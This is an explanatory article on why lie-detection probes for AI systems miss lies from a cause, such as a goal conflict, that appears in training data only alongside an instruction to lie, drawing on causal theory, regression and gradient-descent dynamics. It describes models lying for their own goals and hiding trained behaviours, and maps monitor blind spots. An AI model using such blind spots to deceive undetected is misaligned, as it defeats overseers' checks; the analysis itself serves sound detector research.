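# Redundant Causes of Harmful Behavior That Trained Detectors Ignore

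## How can a real cause of bad behavior leave no trace in the labels?

Developers who worry that an AI system might lie, sabotage its work or otherwise misbehave often train a classifier, called a detector, to catch it. The detector takes in what the watched system (the monitored model) wrote, or the numbers the model computed while writing, and outputs a score for how likely the bad behavior is. Developers fit it to examples that people or other AI systems have labeled as bad or harmless. A redundant cause is a condition that is enough on its own to produce the bad behavior, but that appears in those examples only alongside another condition that is also enough. A detector can ignore a redundant cause completely and still classify every training example correctly, but it may then miss the bad behavior when that cause occurs alone.

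Lie detectors are a convenient example. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model making it believes it to be false. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, built a typical detector for such statements. Each training example was a prompt, a response and a label, 1 for deceptive and 0 for truthful. They recorded the monitored model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) at its middle layer, near the end of the response, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from them. Researchers call a small detector of this kind a probe. It gives each response a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A flag on a truthful response is a false positive. The subject here is false negatives, which are lies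 the probe doesn't flag.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked each model a question neutrally to record its belief, asked again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the answers that conflicted. The review changed about a quarter of the labels. Even after this review, the detector trains on only a yes or no for each transcript, which records whether the model lied but not why.

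### A hundred transcripts

Suppose an assistant lies under two conditions. Cause A is an instruction to lie. Cause B is a conflict between the truth and a goal the assistant holds: it lies because honesty would hurt the goal. Each is a sufficient cause, meaning that it produces the lie without help from the other. (Both kinds of lying have counterparts in the laboratory. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models with prompts that told them to lie, and also on models trained to have a hidden behavior, such as subtly promoting themselves over rival systems, and to deny it when asked.)

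The developers collect 100 transcripts and label all of them correctly. Then they train a detector, and it ends up with the rule "flag A".

| A: told to lie | B: truth would hurt a goal | Does the assistant lie? ("A or B") | Output of "flag A" | Training transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no flag | 50 |
| yes | no | yes | flag | 40 |
| yes | yes | yes | flag | 10 |
| no | yes | yes | no flag | 0 |

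The rule is right in all 100 cases, but it would be wrong on every transcript in the last row, the missing combination where the goal conflict acts without an instruction. More data from the same source would not help, since a million transcripts in these proportions would still leave that row empty. A held-out test set from the same source would not reveal the problem either, because the detector would again score 100%. If a share *q* of the lies in actual use come from B alone, the detector catches a share 1 − *q* of all lies, or 70% when *q* is 30%. Everything it flags is a lie, so no complaints about false alarms would alert anyone to the lies it misses.

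Two yes-or-no inputs make four rows, and a rule assigns an answer to each row, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The three filled rows fix three of the answers, so only "A" and the correct rule, "A or B", have no training error. Both fit the labels equally well, so the choice between them must come from the training method.

B does correlate with lying in these data. All 10 transcripts with B contain a lie, compared with 40 of the 90 (44%) without it, so someone who looked at B alone would suspect it. The association disappears once we control for A, because the assistant lies in every transcript with A, whether or not B is present, and B never occurs without A. B therefore leaves no trace in the labels beyond what A already accounts for, and a detector that has A gains nothing on its training examples by adding B.

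### The comparison that the data lack

To force the detector to use B, the data would have needed a pair of transcripts that match in A but differ in B and in their labels. Call a pair that differs in only one cause and also in its labels a decisive comparison for that cause. The data contain 2,000 decisive comparisons for A, because each of the 50 transcripts with neither cause can be paired with each of the 40 with A only. They contain none for B. Pairing the 40 transcripts with A only with the 10 that have both causes gives 400 pairs that differ only in B, but both transcripts in every pair are lies. Any other pair that differs only in B would need a transcript with B but not A, and the data have none.

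In philosophy, Baumgartner and Falk develop nearly the same notion in *Boolean Difference-Making*. They defend a regularity theory, which reduces causation to patterns in which conditions occur together. A factor's "difference-making pair" is two cases, one with both the factor and the effect and one with neither, where every alternative sufficient condition is absent from both cases. They prove that a formula of the type "A or B, if and only if lie" has no redundant parts exactly when every factor in it has such a pair. B has no such pair in the three filled rows, so their procedure removes it, leaving the detector's rule, "A, if and only if lie".

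They apply the procedure to a complete list of the combinations that the world contains, though, and a training set is no such list.

### Four situations that look alike

The running example has what can be called the nested pattern: B occurs only with A, while A also occurs without B. It is easy to run this together with three other situations in which a detector also misses something. With the same hundred transcripts dealt out differently, two of them look like this:

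| Situation | Neither | A only | Both | B only | Rules with no training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested pattern | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | "A"; "A or B" |
| Paired pattern | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | "A"; "B"; "A or B"; "A and B" |
| B absent from the data | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | "A"; "A or B"; "A but not B"; "exactly one of A and B" |

In the paired pattern, the two causes are always either both present or both absent. Statisticians call the extreme case collinearity, an exact or nearly exact linear relation among the inputs of a regression. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, covers it under underspecification, which it defines as several features each allowing 100% accuracy on the training set. Its example is a "diagonal" dataset in which every shape has its own color, so a classifier could get every label right using either shape or color. The nested pattern does not quite meet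 that definition. "Flag B" gets only 60 of the 100 transcripts right, so A fits the labels better than B does, and adding B to A does not improve the fit. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) comes closer to the nested pattern, because it describes a problem in which the training data cannot settle which predictive patterns will still matter at test time.

If B is absent from the data altogether, the detector fails for the ordinary reason that B is new to it, as when Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did far worse on kinds of lies left out of their training. Nested data at least include B, in ten transcripts, but B never decides the label in any of them.

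A shortcut, by contrast, is a cue that predicts the label in training but is not what the label is meant to track. If every instruction to lie in the training set is in capital letters, and the detector relies on the capitals, it will flag harmless text in capitals and miss instructions to lie in lower case. The fix is to make the detector stop using the cue. Doing that to A in the running example would be a mistake, because A is a good reason to raise a flag. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a model cannot use all the cues of a diagonal dataset at once when they later predict different labels. Two sufficient causes never conflict in this way, so the correct rule uses both.

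The labels alone cannot show whether a factor is a redundant cause or an idle cue. Baumgartner and Falk give an example that illustrates this, though they use it for another purpose. A city has power if its nuclear plant is running, or if its wind farm is running and there is wind. An alarm sounds if either installation is down. Whenever the alarm is silent, the plant is running and the city has power, but the plant sometimes runs while the alarm sounds. This is the nested pattern again, with the plant as A and the silent alarm as B. Removing the redundant factor is correct here because the silent alarm does not power the city, but in the running example the same step on the same pattern discards a real cause. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the table, such as an experiment that sets B while keeping A off.

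### In what sense is B still a cause?

The instruction was enough to produce the lie. Whether the goal conflict was also a cause, and whether the detector was right to ignore it, depends on which causal question we ask. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. The goal conflict is a type-level cause of lying. The assistant works by the equation lie = A or B, where A is the instruction and B is the goal conflict, so an experimenter who switched B on with A off would get a lie, even if no one has collected such a transcript. A strict regularity theorist could reply that if B never acts alone, in training or afterwards, then nothing makes it a cause. That may be right, but in that case a detector that ignores B would never miss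 a lie.

Actual causality is harder to establish because of the ten transcripts with both causes. Under the but-for test, the usual test in law, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. But in these transcripts, the assistant would still lie for its goal if the instruction were removed, and would still lie as instructed if the goal conflict were removed. By the but-for test, neither one caused the lie, which can't be right. This is overdetermination, where two causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. The standard example, which appears in Halpern (2008), *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, is a forest fire after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes.

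The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a repair, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" test, or NESS. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set is not sufficient without it. The set containing only B is sufficient for the lie and the empty set is not, so B caused the lie in each of the ten transcripts. By the same argument, so did A. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, treats an equation like "lie = A or B" as two causal laws, "if A, then lie" and "if B, then lie", each of which works regardless of the other.

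*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* contains the serious objection that Wright's original test does not define "sufficient". For example, if Victoria drinks poisoned tea but someone shoots her dead before the poison acts, the poison and the drinking still look sufficient for her death, even though the bullet killed her. Beckers uses equations to define sufficiency, checking it one mechanism at a time along the chain from cause to effect. This rules out the poison as a cause, provided the equations include a variable for whether it took effect.

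Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed other variables to be held fixed while applying it. Their 2001 and 2005 versions let us suppose that the instruction (A) was never given. The lie then depends on the goal conflict (B), so B is a cause, and by symmetry so is A. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets other variables be held only at their actual values. Since the instruction was in fact given, removing B alone changes nothing. Only removing both prevents the lie, so the cause is the pair, A *and* B, and each is merely "part of a cause".

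So the same ten transcripts have two causes under NESS and the older Halpern-Pearl versions, but one joint cause under the newer version. This difference probably doesn't matter much. Halpern counts it as a possible advantage that the newer version distinguishes "either is enough" from "both are needed", but concedes that there is no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. In *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), every definition compared passes on overdetermination, though according to a footnote the 2015 version does so only through joint causes.

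NESS and Halpern-Pearl disagree more seriously in other cases, such as this one adapted from Beckers. An assistant lies if it has both a goal and an opportunity, or if an operator tells it to. The operator tells it to lie exactly when there is no opportunity. Suppose the assistant has the goal but no opportunity, so the operator tells it to lie and it does. Under NESS, the goal did not cause the lie. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition counts the goal as a cause because it allows us to suppose that there was an opportunity, in which case the lie would have depended on the goal.

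B really would have done nothing in those ten transcripts if the assistant checked for instructions first and consulted its goal only when it found none. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this structure as preemption: two routes could each have produced the outcome, but one runs and keeps the other from operating. In Halpern's forest-fire example, which has the same structure, only the route that ran is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. Preemption would leave every label in the running example unchanged, but it might change a probe's inputs, since the ten transcripts might contain signs of the goal conflict and no sign of a lie told to serve it.

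The theories disagree about B only in transcripts where A is also present. The detector has no examples of B without A. In that combination there is no instruction and the assistant lies, but it would have told the truth without the goal conflict. B is therefore a but-for cause. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl versions, and Beckers shows the same for NESS, so the theories agree that B is a cause here.

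## What does regression do with causes that always occur together?

With linear regression, we can work out by hand what a detector does with a redundant cause. The method multiplies each input by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the results together with a constant, the intercept. For the lying assistant, the score is

score = *c* + *a*·A + *b*·B

where A (the instruction to lie) and B (the goal conflict) are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of squared differences between the scores and the labels. To turn this into a detector, we flag every score above one half. The main results below carry over to logistic regression, which passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve.

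### The paired pattern has no unique solution

In the paired pattern, 50 of the 100 transcripts have neither cause and 50 have both. To fit every label exactly, *c* must be 0 and *a* + *b* must be 1. Nothing else constrains the coefficients, so (*a*, *b*) could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or (7, −6). But a transcript with B alone gets the score *b*, which is 0, 1, 0.5 or −6 for these four choices.

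Linear algebra gives the general reason. Write the data as a matrix *X* with one row per transcript and three columns, for the constant 1, A and B. Least squares has a unique solution only if no column is a combination of the others. Here the A and B columns are identical, so the matrix has rank 2 instead of 3, and *X*ᵀ*X*, which the usual formula needs to invert, has no inverse:

| *X*ᵀ*X* | constant | A | B |
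|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Adding 1 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* changes no score in the training data. We can repeat this step any number of times in either direction, so there are infinitely many solutions.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it would produce different distributions of data. In the paired pattern, *a* + *b* is identifiable, but *a* and *b* individually are not.

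*Estimability Tools for Package Developers* (Lenth, 2015) points out that a rank-deficient model still makes some predictions that are uniquely estimable, meaning that every least-squares solution agrees on them. Here, all solutions predict 0 for a transcript with neither cause and 1 for a transcript with both. They differ only on transcripts with A alone or B alone, which are the cases we'd want the detector for.

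### What statistical packages do with the duplicate column

R, a free statistics language, still fits the model when two causes always occur together. According to the R Project's *Fitting Linear Models*, this was an error by default in S, the older language on which R is based, but not in R. R omits the coefficient of any term that it cannot estimate separately from the terms before it (RDocumentation). If the formula lists A before B, the result is *a* = 1 and *b* = NA ("not available"), and the printed summary includes the note "1 not defined because of singularities". The note is visible but cryptic. When a user asked the R mailing list what it meant, Ripley (2008) answered with a three-line example in *lm, coefficient 'not defined because of singularities'?*.

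R gives a more useful warning at the next step. The R Project's *Predict method for Linear Model Fits* describes a check of whether each new case is estimable. By default, R warns the user if any case is not. A user who asked for the score of B alone would get 0 and a warning not to trust it. An optional setting returns NA instead of 0.

The statistics package Stata prints a note that it has omitted a variable "because of collinearity", according to the manual page for its *rmcoll* command. Hardin writes in *Why do estimation commands sometimes omit variables?* that the choice of which variable to omit is "somewhat arbitrary". Using data on 74 cars, Hardin built an artificial variable out of price, weight and engine displacement and added it to a regression that already contained all three. Stata dropped weight and kept the artificial variable, which had a p-value of 0.012.

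Of these packages, SAS reports the most detail. It sets the coefficient of the later column to zero, prints the exact relation among the columns, and marks the coefficients of the other columns in that relation as biased. Users of other packages can easily overlook this bias. After the package drops B, the coefficient on A is 1 because it includes whatever B contributed, so it doesn't estimate the effect of A alone.

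Machine-learning libraries give less warning. The opening example in *Linear Models*, part of the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, has two identical inputs. Each gets a fitted coefficient of 0.5, and no warning appears. According to the *LinearRegression* documentation, the fitted object stores the rank of the input matrix, so a user who checks it can find the problem.

According to its documentation, statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, does not raise an error when a matrix has dependent columns, so users have to check the rank themselves. In an example from Khor (2019), in *PSA*, two perfectly collinear inputs get coefficients of 0.3973 and 0.7946. Both have tiny standard errors and a t-statistic of 116, which would normally indicate very precise estimates. The only warning in the summary is a note below the table that there "might" be strong multicollinearity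 problems.

On the hundred paired transcripts, with A listed before B, the packages would give these results:

| Package | Coefficients on A and B | Score for B alone | Does the user hear about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 and NA | 0 | note in the summary; warning when predicting B alone |
| Stata | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 or 1 | note above the results |
| SAS | 1 and 0 | 0 | message showing the relation; flags on coefficients |
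| statsmodels | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | note below the summary table |
| scikit-learn | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | only by checking the stored rank |

In R and SAS, listing B first would change its score from 0 to 1. The order of the two variables would then determine whether the detector catches a goal-driven lie.

### Penalties settle the matter by scale

Probes have thousands of inputs, and people usually fit them with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty makes the solution unique, or nearly so, but it isn't based on what causes lying. With these data, whether the regression puts more weight on A or B depends on the size of the inputs.

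To see this, let A still take the values 0 and 1, but let B take the values 0 and *s*. (In a probe, *s* would correspond to how far the monitored model's activations shift when B is present, compared with how far they shift for A, if the two shifts are at right angles.) An exact fit now requires *a* + *s*·*b* = 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to *a*² + *b*². As we weaken the penalty, the ridge solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest *a*² + *b*², known as the minimum-norm solution. Geometrically, this is the point closest to the origin on the line *a* + *s*·*b* = 1, so it lies in the direction (1, *s*). Scaling that direction to satisfy the equation gives

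*a* = 1/(1 + *s*²) and *b* = *s*/(1 + *s*²)

A transcript with B alone scores *s* times *b*, or *s*²/(1 + *s*²). The detector misses the lie if *s* = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.2, and catches it if *s* = 2, which gives 0.8, even though the assistant's reasons for lying are the same in both cases.

When *s* = 2, however, A alone scores only 0.2. Any detector that adds up separate contributions has this trade-off if it fits the paired data exactly. Its scores for A alone and B alone must have the same total as its scores for "neither" and "both", which are 0 and 1, so A alone and B alone cannot both score above one half. A lower threshold might help. At 0.15, the ridge detector with *s* = 0.5 would catch B alone, and its score for transcripts with neither cause is still 0. With messier data, a lower threshold would also produce false positives. On these balanced data, ridge-penalized logistic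 regression also scores B alone above one half only if *s* is greater than 1.

The lasso penalizes |*a*| + |*b*| instead of the squares. Raising the score by 1 takes a coefficient of 1 on A or 1/*s* on B, so the exact fit with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on whichever input has the larger scale. At *s* = 0.99, B alone scores 0, and at *s* = 1.01 it scores 1. At *s* = 1, every split of the weight into two non-negative parts has the same penalty, so the solution is not unique. One of scikit-learn's lasso examples has two identical inputs and returns coefficients of 0.6 and 0. The review *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* states that the lasso will "arbitrarily choose one and ignore the others" when inputs are highly correlated.

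*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that the lasso has a unique solution with probability one if the entries of the data matrix come from a continuous distribution. Activations are continuous numbers and two of them are rarely exact copies, so a lasso probe should usually have a unique solution. But uniqueness only means that one answer has the lowest total of error and penalty. If A and B are nearly copies, a tiny difference in scale or noise can still decide which of them gets the weight.

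The elastic net combines the lasso and squared penalties. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, showed that it has a grouping effect, meaning that strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the model together. When inputs are identical, the lasso part of the penalty is the same for every non-negative split of the weight between them, but the squared part is smallest when the split is even, so the solution is an even split. For inputs that are similar but not identical, Zou and Hastie bounded the gap between the two coefficients, and the bound shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1. Their bound covers coefficients with the same sign, and Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, extended it to opposite signs. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* reports that, in logistic regression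 on breast-cancer data, correlated predictors moved in and out of the elastic-net model in groups but entered and left the lasso model abruptly.

Grouping depends on the inputs having similar scales, which analysts usually arrange by standardizing them first. Without that step, it can fail even for perfectly correlated inputs. Suppose a share ρ of the penalty is the lasso part, and the rest is half the sum of squares, as in scikit-learn's version. With a very weak penalty, the paired data give B a nonzero coefficient only if *s* is greater than ρ. The table shows the score for B alone under each penalty, again in the limit of a very weak one:

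| Scale of B (*s*) | Ridge | Elastic net (ρ = 0.5) | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

Standardizing would put every detector in the third row, where B alone scores exactly at the threshold under ridge and the elastic net. A stronger penalty can lower that score below the threshold. In scikit-learn's ridge example, which has two identical inputs and a moderate penalty, each coefficient is about 0.345 and the intercept is about 0.136, so an example with only one of the inputs would score about 0.48. For a probe, standardizing each activation might not equalize A and B, because the monitored model may represent each cause across many activations.

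### A single transcript can settle it the wrong way

If we replace just one of the 50 transcripts that have both causes with one that has only A, the paired pattern becomes the nested pattern. The assistant still lies in the new transcript, so *c* + *a* must be 1 to fit it. Since *c* is 0, *a* must be 1, which leaves *b* = 0. The matrix has full rank again, so the solution is unique and no package needs to drop a column.

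A careful analyst would still notice the collinearity at this stage by checking the variance inflation factor, the standard diagnostic. It measures how much the overlap between inputs inflates the variance of a coefficient's estimate, and it equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in one input that the other inputs can predict. Common rules of thumb treat values above 5 or 10 as high. In the paired pattern, *R*² is 1 and the factor is infinite. With one A-only transcript, the factor is 25.5, still well above both thresholds.

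In the running example, where 40 transcripts have A only and 10 have both, the variance inflation factor is 1.125. A predicts only one ninth of the variation in B, so the standard error of B's coefficient is about 6% larger than it would be if A and B were uncorrelated. By this measure there is little collinearity, but the coefficient on B is still exactly zero.

### Where B's effect went

The correct rule for the assistant is "A or B". Written as arithmetic, it is

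lie = A + B − AB

where AB, the interaction, is 1 only if both causes are present. Subtracting it stops the sum from reaching 2 when they are. In this formula B has an effect of +1, as large as A's. But in the nested pattern B never occurs without A, so B and AB are equal in every row of the data. B's +1 and the interaction's −1 fall on the same ten transcripts and cancel, which leaves lie = A.

We can use the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem to confirm the zero without solving for all the coefficients at once. If we remove from B everything the other inputs can predict and then regress the label on what remains, we get the same coefficient that B has in the full regression. This equality is arithmetic, so it holds whatever process produced the data.

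We remove the part of B that A predicts by subtracting the average of B among transcripts with the same value of A. That average is 0 for transcripts without A and 10/50 = 0.2 for transcripts with A.

| Transcripts | Number | B | Average B for that value of A | Remainder | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 40 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

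B's coefficient is the sum of remainder times label, divided by the sum of squared remainders. The numerator is 40 × (−0.2) + 10 × 0.8 = 0, and the denominator is 40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64 = 8, so the coefficient is 0/8 = 0. In the paired pattern, A predicts B perfectly, so every remainder is zero and the same calculation would give 0/0. That has no value, so a program has to handle it as a special case.

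Real labels contain mistakes, which make B's zero coefficient look more like a real finding. Suppose labelers flip 5% of the labels at random. B's expected coefficient is still zero, with a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about −0.15 to 0.15. The true effect of B acting alone, measured with the same unreliable labels, would be 0.9, far outside that interval. With 10,000 transcripts in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.008, so more data makes the analyst more confident of the wrong conclusion.

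The zero is correct for transcripts in which the assistant was told to lie, but it doesn't mean that goal conflicts don't matter.

Penalties are little help here. In the paired pattern, a larger scale for B could raise its score above the threshold. In the nested pattern the minimum-norm solution gives B zero at any scale, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 is the only exact fit there is. A stronger ridge penalty does give B a small positive coefficient, since shrinking *a* leaves part of each lie unexplained and B can make up some of the difference. With A and B on the same scale, though, that coefficient never exceeds about 0.08, however we set the penalty. Under the lasso it is zero at every strength. (Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, reaches its solution step by step, which gives the order of learning a role that it doesn't have here.)

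The nested pattern is therefore more likely than the paired pattern to mislead someone checking a fitted detector. The paired pattern produces a missing coefficient or a deficient rank, which a careful user can find. The nested pattern passes those checks and gives B a coefficient of zero with a narrow confidence interval, which is also what an analyst would see if B were irrelevant.

### Making the problem visible again

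One way to expose the gap is to add the interaction to the regression as a column of its own:

score = *c* + *a*·A + *b*·B + *d*·AB

In the nested data, the B and AB columns are identical, so the paired pattern recurs, now between B and its interaction with A. The data determine only that *b* + *d* = 0. The correct rule (*b* = 1, *d* = −1) and the detector's rule (*b* = 0, *d* = 0) both satisfy this. The simpler regression avoided this problem only by assuming that *d* = 0, meaning that the effects of A and B are additive, which is false when each cause is enough on its own.

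Adding the extra column brings back the warnings described earlier. R puts interactions after the main terms, so it drops AB and reports *b* = 0, but it also classifies B alone as a case it cannot estimate and warns users who request that score. Stata's *rmcoll* command can report the missing combination directly. Its manual gives an example using repair records for US-made and foreign cars. No foreign car has either of the two lowest ratings, and for each of these empty combinations Stata prints a note that it "identifies no observations in the sample".

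This works when an analyst has a column for each suspected cause. A probe's inputs are activations, and nobody has labeled which activation, or combination of activations, represents a goal conflict. Adding every pairwise product isn't practical, because 4,096 activations would produce about 8.4 million products. That is probably far more than the number of labeled transcripts, and having more columns than transcripts would be enough to make the regression lose rank.

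### The missing assumption

These data violate a condition known in causal inference as positivity, or overlap. To estimate the effect of B while controlling for A, we need transcripts with and without B at each value of A. The probability of B must therefore be strictly between 0 and 1 both when A is present and when it is absent. In the nested pattern, that probability is 0.2 with the instruction and 0 without it, so the condition holds in the first group and fails in the second. In the paired pattern, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the condition fails in both groups.

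Ordinary regression doesn't check for positivity. When A and B are yes-or-no inputs, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell calculation amounts to comparing lie rates with and without B, separately in the group with A and the group without A, and then taking a weighted average of the two differences. Each group's weight is the sum of its squared remainders, so groups where B varies more get more weight. In the running example, the group with A has a weight of 8 and a difference of 0. In the group without A, B's true effect is 1, but B never varies there, so the group gets a weight of 0 and regression drops it from the average without any message.

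A violation can be structural, if B can never occur without A, or it can arise by chance in sampling. If 1% of all transcripts have B alone, a random sample of 100 will contain no such transcripts about 37% of the time. A larger sample would fix the accidental kind. So would a factorial design, in which an experimenter sets A and B independently so that all four combinations occur.

A few examples may still not be enough for the additive detector. If we add one transcript with B alone, correctly labeled as a lie, to the original hundred, the group without A has a weight of about 0.98 against 8 for the other group. B's coefficient therefore rises only to 0.11, and B alone scores 0.13, so the detector misses the transcript we added. It takes seven such transcripts to bring the score above one half. With the interaction column included, one such transcript is enough to give *b* = 1 and *d* =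 −1, which is the correct rule.

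## Why do neural networks learn one sufficient cue and neglect another?

Ordinary least squares goes straight to the best fit. Neural networks, and many probes, find their weights by gradient descent instead. It starts with weights at or near zero, moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the total error on the training examples, and repeats. The order in which a network learns its cues can then affect which ones it ends up using. (A cue here is any feature of the input that predicts the label, whether or not it causes the behavior.)

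### Gradient descent on the hundred transcripts

Logistic regression is a neural network with no hidden layers, so it is small enough to follow by hand. Each transcript's score again depends on the sum *c* + *a*·A + *b*·B, but the sum now passes through the S-shaped curve. At each training step, every transcript contributes a change to the weights of the cues it contains. The change is proportional to the transcript's remaining error, which is its label minus its current score.

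All the weights start at zero, so every transcript scores 0.5 and has an error of one half. A occurs in 50 transcripts, all of them lies, which gives a total push of 25 on its weight. B occurs in only 10, for a total of 5. A's weight therefore moves five times as far as B's in the first step. The intercept doesn't move yet, because the lies push it up by 25 and the honest transcripts push it down by 25. With a step size of 0.01, the weights and scores develop roughly like this:

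| Steps | *a* | *b* | *c* | Score: neither | Score: A only | Score: B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.31 | −0.56 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.83 | −2.7 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1.2 | −5.1 | 0.006 | 0.995 | 0.02 |

For the first four training steps, the detector follows the correct rule. It classifies all 100 transcripts correctly and would also narrowly flag a transcript with B alone. At the fifth step, its predicted probability for B alone falls below one half and stays there. B's weight never shrinks, but the 50 honest transcripts keep pushing the intercept down, and only A's weight grows fast enough to compensate.

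The weights never stop growing, because larger weights always bring the scores a little closer to 0 and 1, but their proportions settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some linear rule can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on logistic regression brings these proportions ever closer to those of the maximum-margin separator. This separator is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares for which *c* + *a*·A + *b*·B is at least 1 for every lie and at most −1 for every honest transcript.

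We can find it directly for the running example. The honest transcripts require *c* to be at most −1. The transcripts with only A require *c* + *a* to be at least 1, so *a* must be at least 2. Setting *c* = −1 and *a* = 2 gives the transcripts with both causes a value of 1, so B's weight can be zero. In this limit, a transcript with only B gets −1, the same as an honest one.

Training approaches the limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to it usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, and more slowly still for some "degenerate" datasets. The running example is degenerate because the transcripts with both causes lie exactly on the margin but contribute nothing to the solution. B's weight keeps growing, roughly as log log *t*, while A's grows as log *t*. B's weight is one fifth of A's after the first step and still about one ninth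 after a thousand.

### What survives if training stops early

Training ends after a finite number of steps, so a real detector stops somewhere on this path. Stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, which leaves B a small positive coefficient. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient descent started from zero and stopped at any step gives weights that point within 45 degrees of the ridge solution with a matching penalty strength. The lengths of the two weight vectors differ by a factor of at most about 3.4.

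Early stopping matches ridge only loosely. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample that happens to resemble the nested pattern. It has two examples with the same label, one containing only the first input and the other containing both. On these data the gap between early stopping and ridge grows without limit, but so slowly that it would hardly matter in practice.

A detector stopped at step 100 therefore keeps some sensitivity to B. It scores B alone at 0.13 and an honest transcript at 0.06, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. With thousands of noisy inputs, a difference that small could easily disappear. The developers would also have no reason to stop at step 4, when the rule was still correct, because held-out transcripts from the same source never contain B alone. The loss on those transcripts keeps falling long after the detector has begun to miss B alone.

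The choice of optimizer can matter more than the stopping time. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, point out that Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient. If every step in the running example used only signs, *a* and *b* would grow by the same amount each time, because the gradients always push both weights up. B alone would then get the same score as A alone, and the detector would catch it.

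Vasudeva and colleagues proved a similar result for a two-layer network with two informative inputs. Plain gradient descent used one of them, while the sign-only version of Adam used both. In their experiments on four standard benchmarks, two of them text datasets, Adam also gave higher accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy.

This can't be relied on for probes. The calculation for the running example needs A and B to have one input each, but in a monitored model's activations they are probably mixed across many. Sign-only steps also give the same size of update to the weight on an input that correlates with the label by accident.

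### Gradient starvation

Only the ten transcripts with both causes contribute to the gradient on B's weight. Their combined gradient has a magnitude of 5 at the start. By step 100 they score about 0.98, mostly because of A, and the gradient has fallen to about 0.2. If the same ten transcripts contained B without A, they would score 0.13 at that point and their combined gradient would be 8.7.

Once one cue classifies an example correctly, the example has little error left, so its other cues get almost no gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

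Their theorem covers exactly the nested pattern, in a network with one hidden layer. Every example of one class has a first feature, a share λ of them also has a second, and the other class has neither. They proved that if the first feature's weight starts at least 1/λ times as large as the second's, it stays that far ahead. In the running example λ is 10/50, or 0.2, so this is the same factor of five as in the first step of logistic regression. If training stops once the network is 99% confident on the whole class, its confidence on an example with only the second feature is at most 71%. Training on to 99.99% raises that bound only to 86%. (These figures are above one half because the network has no intercept, so an example with neither feature would score 50%. In the running example the falling intercept takes B alone well below that.)

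In another experiment, the researchers brightened every dog photograph in a training set and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a standard deep network to tell the animals apart. The network scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The animals' shapes were visible in every training photograph, but brightness alone was enough to get the labels right.

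Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave this a general definition in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In their analysis, each training example has a number between 0 and 1 that tracks how much it still drives learning. When two features share examples, the stronger one lowers these numbers quickly, which leaves less learning signal for the weaker one. They proved that starvation occurs in a simplified network with two such features of unequal strength.

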